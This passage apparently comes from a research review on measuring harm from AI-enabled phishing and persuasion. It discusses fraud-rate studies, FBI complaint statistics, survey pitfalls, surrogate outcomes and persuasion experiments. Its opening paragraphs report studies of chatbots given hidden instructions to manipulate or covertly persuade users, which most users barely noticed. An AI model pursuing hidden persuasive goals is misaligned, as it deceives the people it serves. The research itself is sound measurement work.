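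Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, went further and labelled manipulative tactics during the conversation. Their 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Those who saw the labels and explanations changed their beliefs 78% less than those who didn't. But everyone talked to a manipulative chatbot, so we can't tell whether the labels and explanations improved people's judgement or made them more distrustful in general. Including an honest chatbot, with some false warnings, would have let the researchers test whether people also began to reject good advice.

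In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some users a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. A control group used an ordinary chatbot. Over the eight weeks, users of the persuasive chatbot rated it only 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for "trying to persuade" them than the control group rated theirs. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it, but didn't send detectably fewer messages. But the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, so people who would otherwise have left had a reason to stay.

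Flagging a chatbot is the closest counterpart to reporting a phishing email, because it could protect other people. A security team can delete a reported email from every inbox, but a chatbot writes something different for each user, so a flag would help others only if the provider could trace the problem to the chatbot's instructions or to whoever wrote them. A study could measure flagging by adding a flag button, giving some participants an honest chatbot, and recording who pressed the button and when. Flags on the honest chatbot would give the false-alarm rate, and the timing would show whether people flagged the manipulation before or after it had changed their minds.

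## Measuring account takeover, fraud and financial loss

Researchers in the experiments described so far stopped before anyone could be badly hurt. Going further would be unethical. A researcher who took money from people's bank accounts to test a phishing email would be committing fraud, and asking for informed consent first would reveal the deception.

Serious harm is also too rare for most experiments to detect. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) reports about nine manual hijackings a day per million active Google users in 2012 and 2013. In a manual hijacking, a person rather than a program breaks into the account and exploits it. At that rate, 10,000 people followed for a month would experience fewer than three manual hijackings on average.

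Evidence about harm therefore comes mostly from company logs, complaints to the police and surveys of victims of real crime. Nobody randomises who gets attacked, so these sources are much more useful for describing losses than for identifying their causes.

### From a fake page to a fraudulent payment

In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) followed real phishing attacks further than any of the simulations could. They worked with a large financial company whose customers were often targeted, using data from October 2018 to September 2019.

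Many phishing pages load images or scripts directly from the website they imitate, and some send visitors on to the real site after taking their details. Either way, the real company's server receives a request that shows which page it came from. If the browser holds a cookie from an earlier visit to the real site, the company can link the request to a customer account. The researchers matched these requests to lists of known phishing sites, separated out automated traffic, and checked which customers later had a fraudulent transaction.

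This method cannot detect a fake page that loads nothing from the company and never links back to it. It detected about 39% of the known phishing hostnames aimed at the company.

| Source of the request | Requests logged |
|---|---|
| Customers the company could identify | 4.8 million |
| Automated crawlers | 3.8 million |
| Everyone else | 10.8 million |

Oest and colleagues describe the 4.8 million as "victims" in their abstract, but their table shows that these are requests. One person could generate several, and the average victim loaded 2.43 pages. Dividing by that figure suggests between 1.2 and 2 million visits, depending on whether returns to the real site count as page loads. They don't disclose the number of people, which is lower still if some visited more than one fake site.

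### What the 7.42% counts

The study's best-known result is that 7.42% of the distinct identified customers who visited a fake page later had a fraudulent transaction on their accounts. This is not a share of everyone who received a phishing email, and it leaves out the 10.8 million requests from people the company couldn't identify.

The abstract also says that these visitors supplied their credentials, but the researchers inferred this from the later fraud and didn't see what anyone typed. The share who gave up a password could be well above 7.42%, since a thief may never use a stolen password, or the company may block the payment.

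The 7.42% rate is for people and the 4.8 million figure counts requests, so multiplying them, which gives about 356,000, is not a sound way to estimate the number of defrauded customers. Using 1.2 to 2 million instead gives roughly 90,000 to 150,000, which is still only a guess.

The study also had no comparison group of similar customers who hadn't visited a fake page, so some of the fraud may have had another cause, such as a password leaked elsewhere. But the timing suggests that the phishing caused most of it. The first fraudulent transactions came less than an hour after the visit, the average delay was 5.19 days, and only about 4% happened after two weeks. Unrelated fraud would probably have been spread more evenly over time.

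The 7.42% fraud rate that Oest and colleagues report may be too low for two reasons. The company could see fraud only on its own systems, and a thief could also use the stolen details elsewhere. The researchers also had an ethical duty to tell the company which accounts they found at risk, and the company secured them, which presumably prevented some of the fraud the study was trying to measure. Oest and colleagues call the rate a lower bound for a different reason, that their method can't detect fraud against unidentified visitors. This makes the number of victims a lower bound, but not the rate, because those visitors are missing from the denominator too, and many of them may have had no account with the company to steal from.

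The figure is close to the highest click-to-payment rate in Heiding's economic model (7.9%), but it is probably too high to use for mass mailings in an estimate of AI risk. The identified customers in Oest's study already had accounts at the company the attackers were imitating, whereas a mass mailing also brings in clicks from people without one, who are less likely to be defrauded.

### A few campaigns do most of the damage

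The abstract also gives the average campaign length as 21 hours, measured from the first victim visit to the last. About nine of those hours came before anti-phishing services detected the attack, and about twelve came after. When the researchers grouped the fake pages by web domain, the average campaign lasted 13.55 days. Attackers kept adding new pages to the same domain as the old ones were blocklisted, and one of the largest campaigns ran for 259 days.

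With the pages grouped this way, the top 10% of attacks produced 89.13% of the requests from identified customers. This is a share of visits to fake pages, and the fraud itself may have been more or less concentrated. Making the top 10% of attacks 12% bigger would add about as many visits as doubling all the others. An experiment that tests whether AI improves a typical phishing email could miss most of the added risk if AI mainly helps the most capable criminals, or overstate it if AI mainly helps amateurs.

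Oest and colleagues also found that visitors who loaded more pages than average on a fake site and then returned to the company's real site were about ten times as likely as other visitors to have a fraudulent withdrawal later. This is probably because the more elaborate fake sites asked for identity documents and card details as well as a password, and these visitors had filled in more of the forms.

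### What thieves do with a password

Bursztein and colleagues studied what happens between the theft of a password and the loss of money. They used Google's records from 2011 to 2014, starting with 100 phishing pages that criminals had built with Google Forms. On average, visitors submitted the form in 13.7% of page views, with rates for individual pages ranging from 3% to 45%. The researchers assumed the entries were genuine. Nearly all the stolen email addresses belonged to universities, so the average may not hold for other targets.

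E-Commerce Times' *Phishers' Attacks Pay Off Nicely* misdescribed the lowest rate, 3%, as a share "of the people targeted". That group includes everyone who ignored the email, whom the study didn't count. If 5% of recipients had clicked, a 13.7% submission rate among them would mean that about 0.7% of recipients gave up their details.

To see how quickly thieves act, the researchers made up 200 sets of Google credentials and typed each into a different phishing page. Thieves tried 20% of them within 30 minutes and half within seven hours. This is a good way to avoid the ethical problem, because it records real criminals misusing a password that belongs to nobody. But it can't measure a loss, because a decoy account holds no money and has no contacts to deceive.

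A hijacked account doesn't always lead to a loss either. The hijackers spent an average of three minutes deciding whether an account was worth exploiting, mostly by searching the mailbox for terms such as "wire transfer" and "bank". They abandoned accounts that looked unpromising and spent another 15 to 20 minutes on the rest. A language model could read a mailbox much faster. If the hijackers' limited time protected the less valuable accounts, AI could increase losses without making phishing emails more convincing, and click rates would not capture that increase.

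A study that follows only the original recipient of a phishing email will miss some of the harm, because the person who loses money may never have seen that email. Hijackers commonly wrote to the account owner's contacts, claiming that the owner had been mugged abroad and needed a loan. They also sent these contacts phishing emails, and over the next 60 days the contacts' accounts were hijacked at 36 times the rate of randomly chosen users' accounts. Part of that gap may exist because friends resemble each other, for example by attending the same poorly protected university.

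How a thief gets a password also affects how useful it is. In 2017 data from Google, the stolen password matched the victim's current Google password for about 25% of phishing victims, 12% of people whose computers had software that recorded their typing, and 7% of people caught in data breaches at other companies. Phishing victims were about 400 times as likely as a random user to have their account hijacked.

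These measurements date from 2011 to 2019, before chatbots were used to write phishing emails, and login security has changed since then. They still show which stages follow a password theft and how to observe them, but the rates may be out of date.

### What complaint totals include

The most detailed recent figures on money lost come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where people in the US report online crime to the FBI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints and losses of $20.877 billion, which is 26% more than was lost in 2024. The report was released on 6 April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

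| Crime type | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,127 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,374 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,005 |

Phishing ranks first by complaints and thirteenth by losses in the FBI's report, but the loss ranking may understate the harm because the FBI assigns only one crime type to each complaint. Business email compromise, for example, means taking over or imitating a business contact's account to redirect a payment. If a thief got into that account through a phishing email, the FBI could record the whole loss under business email compromise and none of it under phishing. The report separately lists about 4,700 complaints of account takeover, with losses of $359.7 million, or about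 $77,000 per complaint.

The totals leave out victims who never complain. AARP, an American organisation for older people, says reported losses are probably only a fraction of actual losses. The totals also leave out some costs to victims who do complain. The FBI reports just $32 million in losses from 3,611 complaints about ransomware, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The figure is low because it excludes lost business, wages, equipment and outside help, and because some organisations report no loss at all.

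Reported losses can also be too high. Some people file more than once, and the FBI tries to remove duplicate losses but warns that it can't always do so. Losses reported for "recovery scams", in which criminals offer to get a victim's money back, may include what the victim lost in the original fraud.

Trends in complaints are also hard to interpret. Phishing complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. Phishing against older people is unlikely to have become 17 times as common in two years, so changes in who reports, or in how the FBI sorts complaints, probably explain much of the rise.

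### How one false answer can add billions

Surveys can reach victims who never filed a complaint, but using their answers to estimate a national loss magnifies any error. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley, gives the example of a survey of 1,000 people representing a population of 200 million. Each respondent represents 200,000 people, so each dollar of reported loss adds $200,000 to the national estimate.

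Suppose 20 of the 1,000 respondents each really lost $500, and one other person falsely claims to have lost $50,000.

| Answers counted | Total claimed | National estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 real victims | $10,000 | $2 billion |
| The same, plus the false claim | $60,000 | $12 billion |

One answer has multiplied the estimate by six. An underreported loss can't cancel out that error, because nobody can report a loss below zero. If one of the real victims forgot about their loss, the estimate would fall by only $100 million.

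In a 2006 survey of identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission, the researchers discarded two answers that together would have added $37.3 billion to a loss estimate of $15.6 billion. One was a claim of $999,999 for "theft of intellectual property".

The problem is worse for phishing because so few respondents are victims. Florêncio and Herley calculate that one survey of 4,000 people had an effective sample of about three phishing victims. If 1% of the population are victims and another 1% invent stories, half of the apparent victims could be making it up. Victims may also be more likely to respond than other people. If they are five times as likely, the survey will overstate their share of the population about fivefold.

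The surveys that Florêncio and Herley criticise are old, but their criticism applies to any survey that scales up a few self-reported losses. Complaint totals are less vulnerable to this error, because a false claim of $50,000 to the FBI adds only $50,000 to the total, whereas extrapolating from a survey could multiply the same claim by 200,000.

### Rare large losses and harm without a price

The average loss is a poor guide to what a typical victim loses. In an earlier set of IC3 complaints that Florêncio and Herley cite, the mean loss was $5,580 and the median was $575. The 2025 average of $20,699 is total losses divided by all complaints, including those from people who lost nothing. Among the 181,565 complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency, 18,589 people had lost more than $100,000.

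Small experiments will usually miss rare, large losses. For example, a scam might take $100 from one person in 100 and $100,000 from one person in 1,000. The expected loss is $101 per person, of which $100 comes from the $100,000 losses. A study of 500 people would have a 61% chance of including nobody who lost $100,000, and its estimate of the expected loss would then be about $1 per person.

Much harm has no dollar figure. In 2025 the FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images of the victim. People under 20 made 11,316 of these submissions and reported losing about $1.3 million, an average of about $115 each. People aged 60 and over made 6,121 and lost an average of about $2,400 each. Ranking the groups by money lost would put the youngest victims last, although they may suffer intense fear and shame, and criminals often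 want more images from them rather than money.

The time victims spend sorting out the problem is easier to record than their distress. In the 2006 identity theft survey, the median victim spent four hours, and 5% spent at least 130 hours. Researchers studying phishing or persuasion could ask about this time in a follow-up, along with whether participants had lost access to an account or stopped trusting genuine messages.

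### What "AI-related" means in the FBI's figures

The FBI first published a count of complaints related to AI in its 2025 report. There were 22,364 (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses).

The FBI's definition is very broad: "Information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)." It covers a complaint about a cloned voice. Read literally, it also covers complaints from people who only suspected that a chatbot had written the messages, or who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme run entirely by humans. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million (71%) of the losses, and it is the crime type in which AI is most likely to be part of the sales pitch.

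Press coverage has overstated the certainty of these figures. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, whereas the FBI refers only to a reported link to AI. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". It would be a floor if every complaint in the category involved criminals using AI, but the definition doesn't require that. The true figure for fraud in which criminals used AI could well be higher, since many victims wouldn't know, but the category also includes complaints in which criminals didn't use it.

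The gap between the $632 million and the more than $8 billion in total investment losses is weak evidence that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, although the FBI says it demonstrates this. The same gap would appear if most investment fraud didn't involve AI.

AI-related complaints also report larger losses, averaging about $39,900 compared with $20,699 for all complaints. Most of this difference comes from the mix of crimes:

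| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $12,800 | $1,100 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Tech support fraud | 574 | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,100 | $123,000 |

The FBI's breakdown by crime type covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints, presumably because the rest had no type assigned. If each of those 13,496 complaints had involved the average loss for its crime type, the total would have been about $667 million. The actual total was $799 million, 20% higher. Even this 20% difference doesn't measure what AI adds. People who lost a lot may write longer complaints and be more likely to mention AI, and a few very large losses could account for much of the difference.

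### Attributing a loss to AI

To show that AI caused a loss, an investigator has to establish that the criminal used it and that the loss would otherwise have been smaller or wouldn't have happened. Victims can't easily tell whether the criminal used AI, because people can write fluent emails without it. Better evidence of AI use would include a seized computer, an AI company's record of the criminal's account, or a recording that experts can test for a synthetic voice.

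It is hard to establish how much of a loss AI caused. Romance scams, fake investments and phishing all worked before language models existed, so a criminal without AI might have used an old template or hired someone to write the messages. AI caused only the part of the loss beyond what the criminal would have taken without it.

Suppose AI lets criminals send *v* times as many messages and makes each one *r* times as likely to succeed, while the average loss per victim stays the same. The share of their takings due to AI is then

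**1 − 1 / (v × r)**

For a group of scams that all used AI and took $100 million:

| Messages sent (*v*) | Success per message (*r*) | Loss caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | $0 |
| Same | 1.8 times | $44 million |
| Twice as many | Same | $50 million |
| Twice as many | 1.8 times | $72 million |

The 1.8 is the fairest ratio from the Braunschweig experiment, which compared clicks on AI-personalised and generic emails. Using it here assumes that clicks on either kind lead to losses at the same rate. Heiding's comparison with human experts would put *r* close to 1. The effect on volume is just as uncertain, because doubling the number of messages won't double the number of victims if filters catch the extra messages or they go to the same people.

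The first row matters most for interpreting the FBI's figures. Criminals could have used AI in the crimes behind all 22,364 complaints and still have taken no more than they would have without it. AI could also have caused large losses in cases where the complaint doesn't mention it. The $893 million therefore can't be used as an estimate of the damage AI has done, or even as a lower limit.

Stolen credentials led to fraud for a substantial minority of the customers who reached a fake page in 2018 and 2019. By 2025, thousands of people who reported large losses mentioned AI. Investment fraud was the largest category of loss, at 41% of the FBI's total, and it often depends on weeks of conversation rather than a single click. An AI system's ability to build trust over time may therefore matter more for financial harm than its ability to write a phishing email, though the one-week WhatsApp experiment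 is only a small, indirect test of that.

Sudden changes in criminals' access to AI could help researchers better estimate how much money victims would have lost without it. If an AI company closed the accounts of some scam groups and not others, investigators with access to payment records could compare how much both sets of groups took before and after the closures. The comparison would be imperfect, since the company would probably close the most active accounts first and the groups could switch to another model. But it would use money lost as the outcome, and researchers wouldn't have to defraud anyone.

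## When an early measure can stand in for harm

A medical trial that counted deaths might need thousands of patients and many years, so researchers often record something that happens sooner, such as a change in blood pressure or tumour size. An early, easily measured outcome used in place of the one that matters is called a surrogate outcome. Phishing studies use clicks and captured passwords in the same way.

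Some surrogates work well. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives blood pressure as the well-accepted example. Lowering blood pressure does not benefit a patient immediately, but earlier trials had shown that it reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke. Researchers testing a new drug for high blood pressure therefore had to show only that the drug lowered it.

### The heart drugs that raised deaths

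The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how badly a plausible surrogate can fail. Some people have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and the trial tested whether suppressing these beats with drugs would prevent sudden death. Enrolment began in June 1987, according to Veeva's trial database entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Doctors first gave the drugs openly and randomised only the patients who responded, so they already knew the drugs could improve the surrogate in these patients.

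NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The researchers stopped both drugs in April 1989. They kept testing a third, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that too because of excess deaths. Anyone judging encainide and flecainide by heartbeat recordings alone would have recommended drugs that more than doubled the death rate.

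### Prentice's criterion

In the month the two drugs were stopped, a statistician published a strict definition of a valid surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In simplified notation, his main condition is

**P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)**

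*W* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the true outcome, and the bar means "given". Once we know the surrogate, also knowing the treatment must not help us predict the true outcome any better. Prentice also required the surrogate to predict the true outcome, since otherwise a change in the surrogate would not be evidence of a change in the true outcome.

CAST's surrogate, the suppression of irregular heartbeats, failed this test. Deaths would have fallen if the drugs had affected survival only by suppressing irregular beats and if fewer irregular beats had meant less risk. Deaths rose, so either the drugs harmed patients in some other way or suppressing the beats did not protect them.

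A surrogate that is valid for one comparison may be no use for another. Prentice suggested that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that meet his standard. In one large prevention trial, differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol had not produced the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

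For phishing, let *W* be the lure, *S* a click and *Y* the disclosure of a password. The criterion then requires that the share of clickers who disclose a password be the same for every lure. If that holds, and nobody can disclose without clicking, a lure with twice the clicks gets twice the passwords. A click is a good surrogate for infection by a drive-by download, provided both lures lead to the same page and reach people with similar browsers. The criterion can easily fail for a fake login page.

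### When the lure with fewer clicks is worse

Suppose an organisation tests two lures. Lure A offers free concert tickets, which makes many people curious, but few of them see a reason to log in. Lure B is a payroll notice that interests fewer people, but those who follow the link expect a login page.

| | Lure A | Lure B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients who click | 20% | 8% |
| Clickers who disclose a password | 10% | 50% |
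| Recipients who disclose a password | 2% | 4% |

Judged by clicks, A is two and a half times as dangerous as B. Judged by passwords, it is half as dangerous. The general rule is

**ratio of disclosures = ratio of clicks × ratio of conversion rates**

Lure A's click rate is 2.5 times lure B's, but its conversion rate is only 0.2 times B's, so its overall rate is half of B's. The ranking reverses whenever the lure with more clicks has a conversion rate that is lower by a larger factor than its click rate is higher.

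The same rule shows how much an estimate of AI's effect can depend on a stage that nobody measured. Czybik and colleagues reported that AI personalisation raised clicks about 2.7-fold at Braunschweig, while the fairer comparison between people with public profiles gave 1.8. Their experiment stopped at the click, so the effect on disclosure could be any of these:

| Conversion after a personalised email, relative to a generic one | If clicks rise 2.7-fold | If clicks rise 1.8-fold |
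|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| The same | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Double | 5.4 | 3.6 |

If personalisation truly increases clicks 1.8-fold but halves conversion, it slightly reduces the number of passwords lost. Conversion could plausibly fall or rise. A personalised conference invitation might attract academics who only want to check the programme, or it might build enough trust that more of those who click enter their passwords on the login page.

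In the lateral phishing experiment by Bethany and colleagues, conversion was more than twice as high for the supervisor emails as for the job offers, so changing the story can halve or double it. Changing the writer made little difference for the two topics with enough entries to compare. Clicks are therefore a more reasonable surrogate when two writers tell the same story and link to the same page than when their stories differ.

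### Why correlation across people is not enough

Click rate can be a misleading way to compare lures, even when everyone who gives up a password has clicked. With a fake login page this is always true, because nobody can reach the page without clicking. In an example where 1,000 people receive lure A and another 1,000 receive lure B, the correlation between clicking and disclosing a password is about 0.44, yet the lure with more clicks captures fewer passwords.

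Cancer researchers have met the same problem. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses a pooled analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 breast cancer patients given drugs before surgery. The proposed surrogate was a "pathological complete response", meaning roughly that doctors could find no remaining cancer in the tissue removed. Patients with a complete response had relapses and similar events at less than half the rate of other patients. But across the trials, a treatment's effect on complete response explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those events (R² = 0.03, 95% interval 0 to 0.25).

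Both findings can be true because some patients have less aggressive disease and do well on both measures whatever treatment they get. Similarly, a hurried or trusting employee may be more likely to click and to type a password, whatever the email. This correlation helps identify vulnerable employees, but it doesn't show that a lure that gets more clicks will also get more passwords.

To find out whether an early measure can serve as a surrogate for a later outcome, researchers need many comparisons that measured both, so they can check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the later outcome. Buyse and colleagues call this trial-level surrogacy. In one type of early breast cancer, survival without a recurrence passed this test as a surrogate for overall survival, with an R² of 0.85 across eight trials. Using it could halve the wait for results,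 since a fifth of patients had a recurrence or died within about 6 years, while it took about 13 years for a fifth to die.

Phishing researchers could run the same check across lures. Bethany's experiment allows a very small first test, with six emails. The R² between their click rates and data-entry rates, calculated from the published rates, is above 0.99. Click rates therefore predicted very well which emails would capture more data, although they understated the gaps between topics. This suggests that reversals like the one between lures A and B are not the norm, but the evidence comes from three topics at one university.

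A surrogate can also stop working. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time before the disease worsened was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of only 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that patients could by then get other effective treatments after their disease worsened, which would have weakened the link between worsening and death. In an organisation, two-factor login could weaken the link between a stolen password and a loss, as could a security team that resets the password of everyone who clicks.

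Online platforms have tested early measures against later ones far more often than phishing researchers have. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that a change that helps in the short run rarely hurts in the long run. Netflix researchers, for example, reviewed 200 experiments and found that the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of them.

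This is only mildly reassuring for phishing. The platforms often compared early and late readings of the same measure, such as daily use, whereas a click and a financial loss are different events. The exceptions also included clickbait, which works much like a phishing lure. When Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, mainly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts, for a random group of users, that group was more active after a month but less active after two years.

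### Why not just measure the harm?

Late outcomes avoid these problems, but they are rare, and rare outcomes need large samples. For two equal groups with true rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. In this example, AI doubles the rate of both outcomes:

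| Outcome | Rate without AI | Rate with AI | People needed per group | Expected cases in the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password disclosed | 4% | 8% | About 550 | 22 and 44 |
| Money lost | 0.3% | 0.6% | About 7,800 | 23 and 47 |

The expected number of cases is almost the same in both rows. A study needs enough victims, so when victims are rarer, the sample has to grow roughly in proportion. The rates in the second row are 13.3 times lower, and the sample is about 14 times larger.

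If AI doubled the risk of financial loss, a study with 550 people per group would expect about two victims without AI and three with it, rounded to whole people. The study would have at most about a one in ten chance of getting a statistically significant result. If researchers then reported "no significant effect on financial loss", readers could easily mistake that for evidence that the AI was safe.

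Reporting a confidence interval makes it harder to mistake zero observed losses for zero risk. If none of 550 people lost money, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, which would mean about 5,000 victims in a campaign that reached a million similar people.

The formula also assumes each person's outcome is independent. If one employee's warning protects a whole department, people in that department tend to share a result, so the study needs an even larger sample.

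### Combining several early outcomes

Researchers don't have to choose a single early measure. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a prediction of the late outcome. The method needs two sets of data: an experiment that recorded only early outcomes, and a separate set of records that includes both the early outcomes and the late one. It has three steps:

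1. In the separate records, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early ones and from people's background characteristics.
2. Use that model to calculate a predicted late outcome for each person in the experiment.
3. Compare the average prediction in the treatment and control groups.

For phishing, suppose records of past attacks show that 5% of people who entered a password later lost money, compared with 0.1% of those who clicked and left. Suppose too that a quarter of clickers in those attacks had entered a password. The predicted number of victims per 1,000 recipients depends on what goes into the index:

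| Early outcomes in the index | Lure A | Lure B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Clicks and passwords | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Adding passwords to the index puts B ahead of A, because clicks no longer all count as equally dangerous. Athey and colleagues make a similar point about advertising. A model trained on informative adverts would predict purchases from clicks, so it would overrate clickbait. Including the time people spend on the website would probably reduce the error.

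The method relies on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** The treatment and control groups are comparable, after adjusting for known characteristics if necessary. Random assignment takes care of this.
- **Surrogacy.** The treatment affects the late outcome only through the early outcomes in the index. This is Prentice's condition, applied to a set of measures. It would fail if AI-written emails captured passwords mainly from finance staff, whose accounts are worth more to a thief, unless the index also took account of people's jobs.
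- **Comparability.** The early outcomes predict the late one equally well in both sets of data. Records from before an organisation introduced two-factor login would fail this.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job training programme in Riverside, California, where researchers had followed people for nine years. Over that period, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The effect over the first six quarters was 11.7 points, so projecting it over all nine years would have given nearly double the measured effect. An index built from those six quarters, using records from three other places in California, gave an estimate of 6.1 points.

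This is an impressive match, but the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they already knew the right answer. An index built from the first quarter alone gave 1.1 points. The data also failed a statistical test of comparability at six quarters, so the close match doesn't mean the assumptions held. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data are consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

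Hidden differences between people can also bias the method, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version designed to deal with them. If careless people both type passwords into fake pages and reuse them elsewhere, past records will overstate how much harm a typed password causes by itself. For this reason, the platform experts were wary of indices built from ordinary records. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment with adverts on the music service Pandora, in which methods based on such records often gave biased estimates and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. Participants also warned that an index learned from one kind of experiment can mislead in another, and that validating an index requires at least some long-run experiments.

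A phishing index would need records that link what people did on a fake page to what they later lost. Few organisations have these, but the financial company studied by Oest and colleagues had something close. It could link the number of fake pages a customer loaded to later fraud. A simulation could record how far people get through a series of fake forms, but researchers would still have to assume that the link between forms and fraud is the same for AI-written lures.

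### Measuring conversion in a subsample

When a later stage takes a lot of work to observe, researchers can measure it for only some of the people who reach it. For example, they can interview some of the people who typed a password to find out whether it was real.

Suppose 5,000 people receive lure A and another 5,000 receive lure B. The platform logs 1,000 clicks for A and 400 for B, and the researchers follow up 100 randomly chosen clickers from each group. If they find 10 genuine disclosures for A and 50 for B, they can estimate disclosure rates among all recipients of 2% for A and 4% for B. B's estimated rate is twice A's, with a rough 95% interval for the ratio of 1.1 to 3.8. This estimate is imprecise, but following up 200 people was enough to show that click rates ranked the two lures in the wrong order.

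The researchers must measure conversion separately for each lure, because applying one rate to both would assume that Prentice's criterion holds, which is what they need to test. They also need to choose people at random and get answers from most of them. As the follow-up survey in the Maryland experiment showed, people who choose to answer can differ from the rest, so a conversion rate based on volunteers could be very wrong.

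A subsample can't solve the problem of rare outcomes. If one clicker in 100 loses money, following up 100 clickers will find about one victim, which is too few to compare two lures. The method works best in the middle of the chain, where conversion is neither rare nor certain.

### When the click rate becomes a target

A measure can also stop tracking harm because people try to improve their scores on it. This is often called Goodhart's law. Click rates are especially prone to it because the organisation being judged usually chooses its own test emails.

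*Categorizing human phishing difficulty*, the paper that proposed the Phish Scale, describes the pressure on security chiefs to justify training budgets to officials who doubt that training works when click rates aren't falling. NIST warns that a low click rate can create a false sense of security, because the emails may have been too easy to spot or may have resembled an earlier exercise. Neither source documents an organisation choosing easy lures on purpose, but a manager could lower the rate without meaning to mislead anyone, for instance by dropping a difficult template because staff had complained about it.

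A modest change in the mix of easy and hard phishing tests can lower a company's click rate. At the financial technology firm that Rozema and Davis studied, people clicked on 7% of easy-to-spot lures and 15% of hard ones. If a company with those rates sent six easy and six hard tests one year, then ten easy and two hard tests the next, its average click rate would fall from 11% to 8.3%. That is a drop of about a quarter, even if every employee responded to each type of email exactly as before. The company's risk would be unchanged, because real attackers wouldn't have made their emails any easier to spot.

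The platform experts described a similar failure, which they called "metric gaming". For example, engagement after 7 days might have predicted engagement after 60 days in past experiments. A team that then sends users a notification every 7 days can raise 7-day engagement without creating the lasting interest it used to reflect.

Switching to another measure doesn't remove the temptation to use easier lures. These would presumably also reduce password entry and increase reports, so all three measures could improve while staff became no safer. A better safeguard is to have someone who isn't judged on the results choose the lures before the year begins, and to send them to randomly chosen groups in different orders, as the San Diego researchers did. The organisation can then compare responses to the same email in January and June among people who haven't seen it before.

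## Belief change and action in AI persuasion experiments

Most experiments on AI persuasion also rely on a surrogate outcome, change in belief. In 2026, two large studies recorded both belief change and what people did.

### How belief change is scored

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used before-and-after ratings on a very large scale. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, and between the two ratings most of them talked with one of 19 language models that tried to win them over. The researchers calculated

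**effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group**

The first rating doesn't appear in the formula, but researchers often use it to adjust for chance differences between the groups. Many studies also average the answers to several questions, because a single answer is noisy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr averaged three sliders, whose answers agreed closely (Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect consistency, was 0.90 before the chat and 0.92 after it).

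Researchers often call one point on such a scale a "percentage point", which is easy to misread. An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move, so it doesn't show that 10% of people changed their minds.

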